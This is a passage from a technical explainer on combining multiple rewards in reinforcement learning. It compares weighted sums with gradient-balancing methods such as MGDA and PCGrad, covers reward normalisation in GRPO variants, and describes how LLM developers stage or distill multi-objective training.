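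They also prove that rewards for states and actions can't express an aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. Silver and colleagues had listed risk-averse utilities among the things a reward can represent, but the two positions are compatible because Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. Such a reward could apply a risk-averse function to the whole return at the end of a run, as language-model trainers can when they score a complete response.

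### Tuned sums against specialised optimisers

Even when a weighted sum expresses the goal, training on it might work badly if the objectives' gradients conflict. Gradient-balancing methods calculate a gradient for each objective and combine them more carefully. One of the best known, MGDA (multiple gradient descent algorithm), uses the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

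With the earlier gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 1), a small step along their sum worsens the second objective. MGDA instead weights them by 5/17 and 12/17, which gives the direction (3/17, 12/17). Its inner product with each gradient is 9/17, so a small step in this direction improves both objectives equally.

Most tests of these methods come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and each has its own loss, a measure of error. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several specialised optimisers with the plain sum of the losses, in which every weight is 1, and found that none consistently beat the sum. The comparison used three image benchmarks, including CelebA, where the network predicts 40 attributes of a face, and one reinforcement-learning benchmark, Meta-World, with 10 or 50 simulated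 robot tasks.

The specialised methods often took much longer. On CelebA, PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of the gradients, was about 35 times slower than training on the sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took roughly 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Earlier studies found that PCGrad beat the sum on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues suspect that one particularly poor result for the sum came from not normalising the rewards. In their own runs, they normalised rewards as they drew each training batch, stored more past experience and penalised large policy parameters. The sum then performed about as well as the other methods. But overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that the methods are equal. The CelebA comparison used only three runs per method, and PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50 robot tasks.

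Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained networks to translate English into two languages, keeping the networks small so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each language pair they trained 54 models with weighted sums, combining nine weightings with six learning rates. MGDA, PCGrad and the other specialised methods produced no better trade-offs than the weighted sums. In most runs the weights these methods set barely changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights.

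Calculating separate gradients also cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues instead used that computing time to train a network four times as deep on a weighted sum, training ran at 5.5 steps per second and the whole front improved.

Their CelebA results suggest why earlier papers disagreed. The table gives average error rates, in per cent.

| Method | Lowest published error | Highest published error | Xin and colleagues' test error |
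|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.71 | 9.99 | 9.23 |
| MGDA | 8.25 | 10.82 | 9.53 |
| PCGrad | 8.69 | 10.01 | 9.35 |

Published results for the same method vary far more than the results of different methods do within a single careful comparison. Xin and colleagues blame poorly tuned baselines, and they suspect that many papers reported scores from the validation data used to choose the model. In their translation experiments, switching among only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed.

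The weights did matter on Cityscapes, a street-scene benchmark with two tasks. One task's loss was about ten times the other's, and most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. A sum with tuned weights is therefore a stronger baseline than a plain sum, but finding the weights takes many runs, and Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive.

### The theoretical reply

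Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, reply that weighted sums can't reach every trade-off, whatever the weights. They analyse linear networks with a shared hidden layer that is too small for all the tasks. With three tasks and one hidden unit, the achievable scores form four curved surfaces. A balanced result can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, which no weighting can select.

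For one hidden unit, they also show that weighted sums reach the whole front if no two tasks' best possible predictions are negatively correlated, after reversing the signs of any of them if needed. With three tasks, reversing one task's predictions changes the sign of two correlations, so the product of all three stays the same. If that product is negative, no choice of signs works.

Hu and colleagues tested such a case by predicting the torques of three robot arms. They trained 100,000 networks, each with a random weighting of the tasks, and the results clustered around solutions that served only one or two of the tasks. MGDA and a faster variant, MGDA-UB, each found a balanced solution that none of the weighted sums had found.

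This doesn't contradict the translation experiments, because the theory predicts no failure with two tasks. Two tasks have only one correlation, and reversing one prediction can always make it positive. CelebA has enough tasks for the problem to arise, but Xin and colleagues compared average errors, which are weak evidence of whether a method can reach every balanced result. If the network is large enough to do all the tasks perfectly, the front shrinks to a single point, which any positive weights can reach. When the network is too small, Hu and colleagues propose choosing at random between two trained networks, like the earlier coin toss between B and D.

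Later work on language models hasn't found a clearly best approach. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that changing the weights during training adds overhead without guaranteed improvement. Lu and Jiang, in the comparison of nine methods described earlier, found that alternatives to fixed weights helped on some models but not reliably.

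### Why balancing gradients doesn't preserve variety

MGDA stops when no small step improves every objective. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, and some weighted average of the gradients there is zero. Kurin and colleagues note that MGDA therefore stops whenever two gradients point in opposite directions, even if one is much longer and a step along their sum would still improve the total.

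Suppose a policy chooses only between B and D. Choosing B more often raises the first score and lowers the second, so the gradients always oppose each other and MGDA stops immediately. A policy that starts with an even mixture keeps it, whereas equal fixed weights would push it towards B. But a policy that starts with 99% B also stays there. MGDA can preserve existing variety, but nothing in the method favours creating or restoring it. Each run also ends at one trade-off, so covering the front requires many starting points or some other way to steer the search.

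*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) adapts the idea to large models. MGDA compares gradients with one entry per parameter, which takes about 10¹² operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. The paper's method, PAMA, compares advantages instead, which takes about ten operations. It replaces every negative advantage with zero, then finds the weighted average closest to zero, which is always the smallest of the resulting values. An answer with advantages of 4 and 1 gets a push of 1, and one with advantages of 4 and −1 gets none.

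He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their proof treats the policy's output as a single number. With several possible answers, the rule can stop too early. Suppose a model gives three answers equally often, with scores of (9, 4), (4, 9) and (2, 2). The averages are (5, 5), and each answer is below average on at least one objective. If PAMA applies its rule to each answer separately, it changes nothing, even though moving probability equally from the third answer to the other two would raise both averages.

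The experiments compared PAMA with MGDA-UB and a fixed weighted sum. Higher rewards are better.

| Model | Reward | Weighted sum | MGDA-UB | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Positive sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

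On the small model, PAMA was better on both rewards. On the larger one, it scored highest on harmlessness but gave the shortest answers, so none of the three methods dominates another. He and Maghsudi ran that experiment only once. Part of PAMA's gain on the small model may also come from ignoring negative advantages, which the MGDA-UB baseline kept.

The weighted sum may also have done poorly because the rewards were on different scales. For the larger models, the length reward was the number of characters divided by 140, with a maximum of about 29, while average harmlessness stayed between −0.28 and 0.44. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same length reward, the weighted sum made answers longer and barely improved their humour, as one would expect if differences in length outweighed differences in humour.

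### When one component drowns out another

In a sum of rewards, the component that varies most has the most influence, even if the designer weights all the components equally. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. One reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and the other is up to 10 points for style.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Total | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
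|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.65 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.09 | −1.82 |

GRPO gives the largest advantage to answer 3, which is wrong, and a negative advantage to answer 1, which is right. Dividing the totals by their standard deviation doesn't help, because it shrinks both components by the same factor.

MO-GRPO (2025) and GDPO (2026) instead normalise each component before adding them. Correctness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it contributes 1 or −1. Style has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.45, so it contributes between −0.82 and 1.63. Answer 2 now has the largest advantage, and both correct answers have positive advantages.

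If mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of component i in the group, the advantage is

Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ = Σ (wᵢ/sᵢ)rᵢ − constant

This is still a weighted sum, with weights of 2 on correctness and 0.41 on style. The designer could have chosen these weights by hand, but the standard deviations change from prompt to prompt, so the weights do too. If seven of eight answers were correct, the standard deviation would be 0.33 and the weight on correctness would rise to 3. A component that hardly varies can also gain a large weight, which amplifies any noise in it. Answer 3 still has a positive advantage, so normalising doesn't guarantee that correctness comes first.

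Separate normalisation also preserves information about how many objectives an answer improves. Suppose a group has two answers, and one scores 0 on both objectives. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and 1 whether the other answer scores 1 on one objective or on both. With separate normalisation, the advantages are −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second.

Normalising doesn't always matter much. In the earlier MuSiQue tests, GDPO did about as well as GRPO.

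Designers can also limit a component's influence directly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times their progress in finding the right documents. A perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one, but an answer scoring 0.4 with full progress still beats one scoring 0.6 with none. When all answers in a group are equally good, only the progress bonus distinguishes them. If the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, the factor of 0.25 cancels and the bonus has the same effect as it would with a weight of 1.

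### What developers use in practice

Policies trained on a single reward have controlled real machines as well as simulated ones. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for fusion research. They combined targets such as the plasma's position, shape and current into one reward and trained a separate policy for each experiment. The operators knew what plasma they wanted and needed one controller to produce it.

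Kong and colleagues describe training one policy with preset weights as the most conventional multi-objective approach for language models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example. The model's training combined automatic checks, a learned reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight.

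Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually turns people's choices between answers into one learned score, which makes the weights harder to see. *LEMUR* (2026) repeats the objection that this can mix up distinct criteria. If people prefer answers that are both friendlier and more accurate, the reward model learns a weighting of friendliness against accuracy that nobody chose.

The mix of training prompts can also act as a set of weights. GLM-4.5V, a model for text and images, was trained with a shared reward system that uses different checks for different subjects, but the developers still decide how often each subject appears. Xin and colleagues show that when a task makes up a share w of each batch, the expected loss gives that task a weight of w. Doubling the share of maths prompts therefore has much the same effect as doubling the weight on maths.

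Gates combine rewards by a rule other than a weighted sum. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas and checks them against nine yes-or-no criteria, five of which have priority. If an idea meets at least four of the five, its reward is the number of priority criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. The paper describes this as lexicographic, but the formula can reverse the intended order. An idea that meets three priority criteria and all four others earns 7, while one that meets all five priority criteria earns only 5.

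A weighted sum would avoid this. If each priority criterion is worth 5 points and each of the other four is worth 1, meeting one more priority criterion always outweighs meeting all four others. Both the gate and the weighted sum give each idea a single number, so the gate doesn't by itself prevent collapse.

Other developers apply different rewards at different stages of training. Alibaba trained its reasoning model QwQ in several stages, using automatic checks for maths and programming together with reward models. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a similar sequence for DeepSeek-R1, with one round of reinforcement learning for reasoning, then further training on selected answers, then a final round of reinforcement learning. No single weighted sum describes the whole process. Each stage starts from the previous one's result and may undo part of it, so the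 order of the stages matters as well as the weights.

In the newest approach, according to Lambert, developers start from a shared model, train a separate teacher for each domain with reinforcement learning, and then train one student on its own answers with guidance from all the teachers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method, and Lambert reports that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. Kong and colleagues had considered training many policies too inefficient for large language models, but this method needs only one teacher per domain, not one for every weighting.

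Training a separate teacher for each domain avoids adding a maths reward to a writing reward during reinforcement learning, although each teacher may still train on a weighted sum within its own domain. The student learns to behave differently on maths and writing prompts, which is different from offering several trade-offs on the same prompt. If the maths teacher always solves a problem the same way, a student that copies it faithfully will too.
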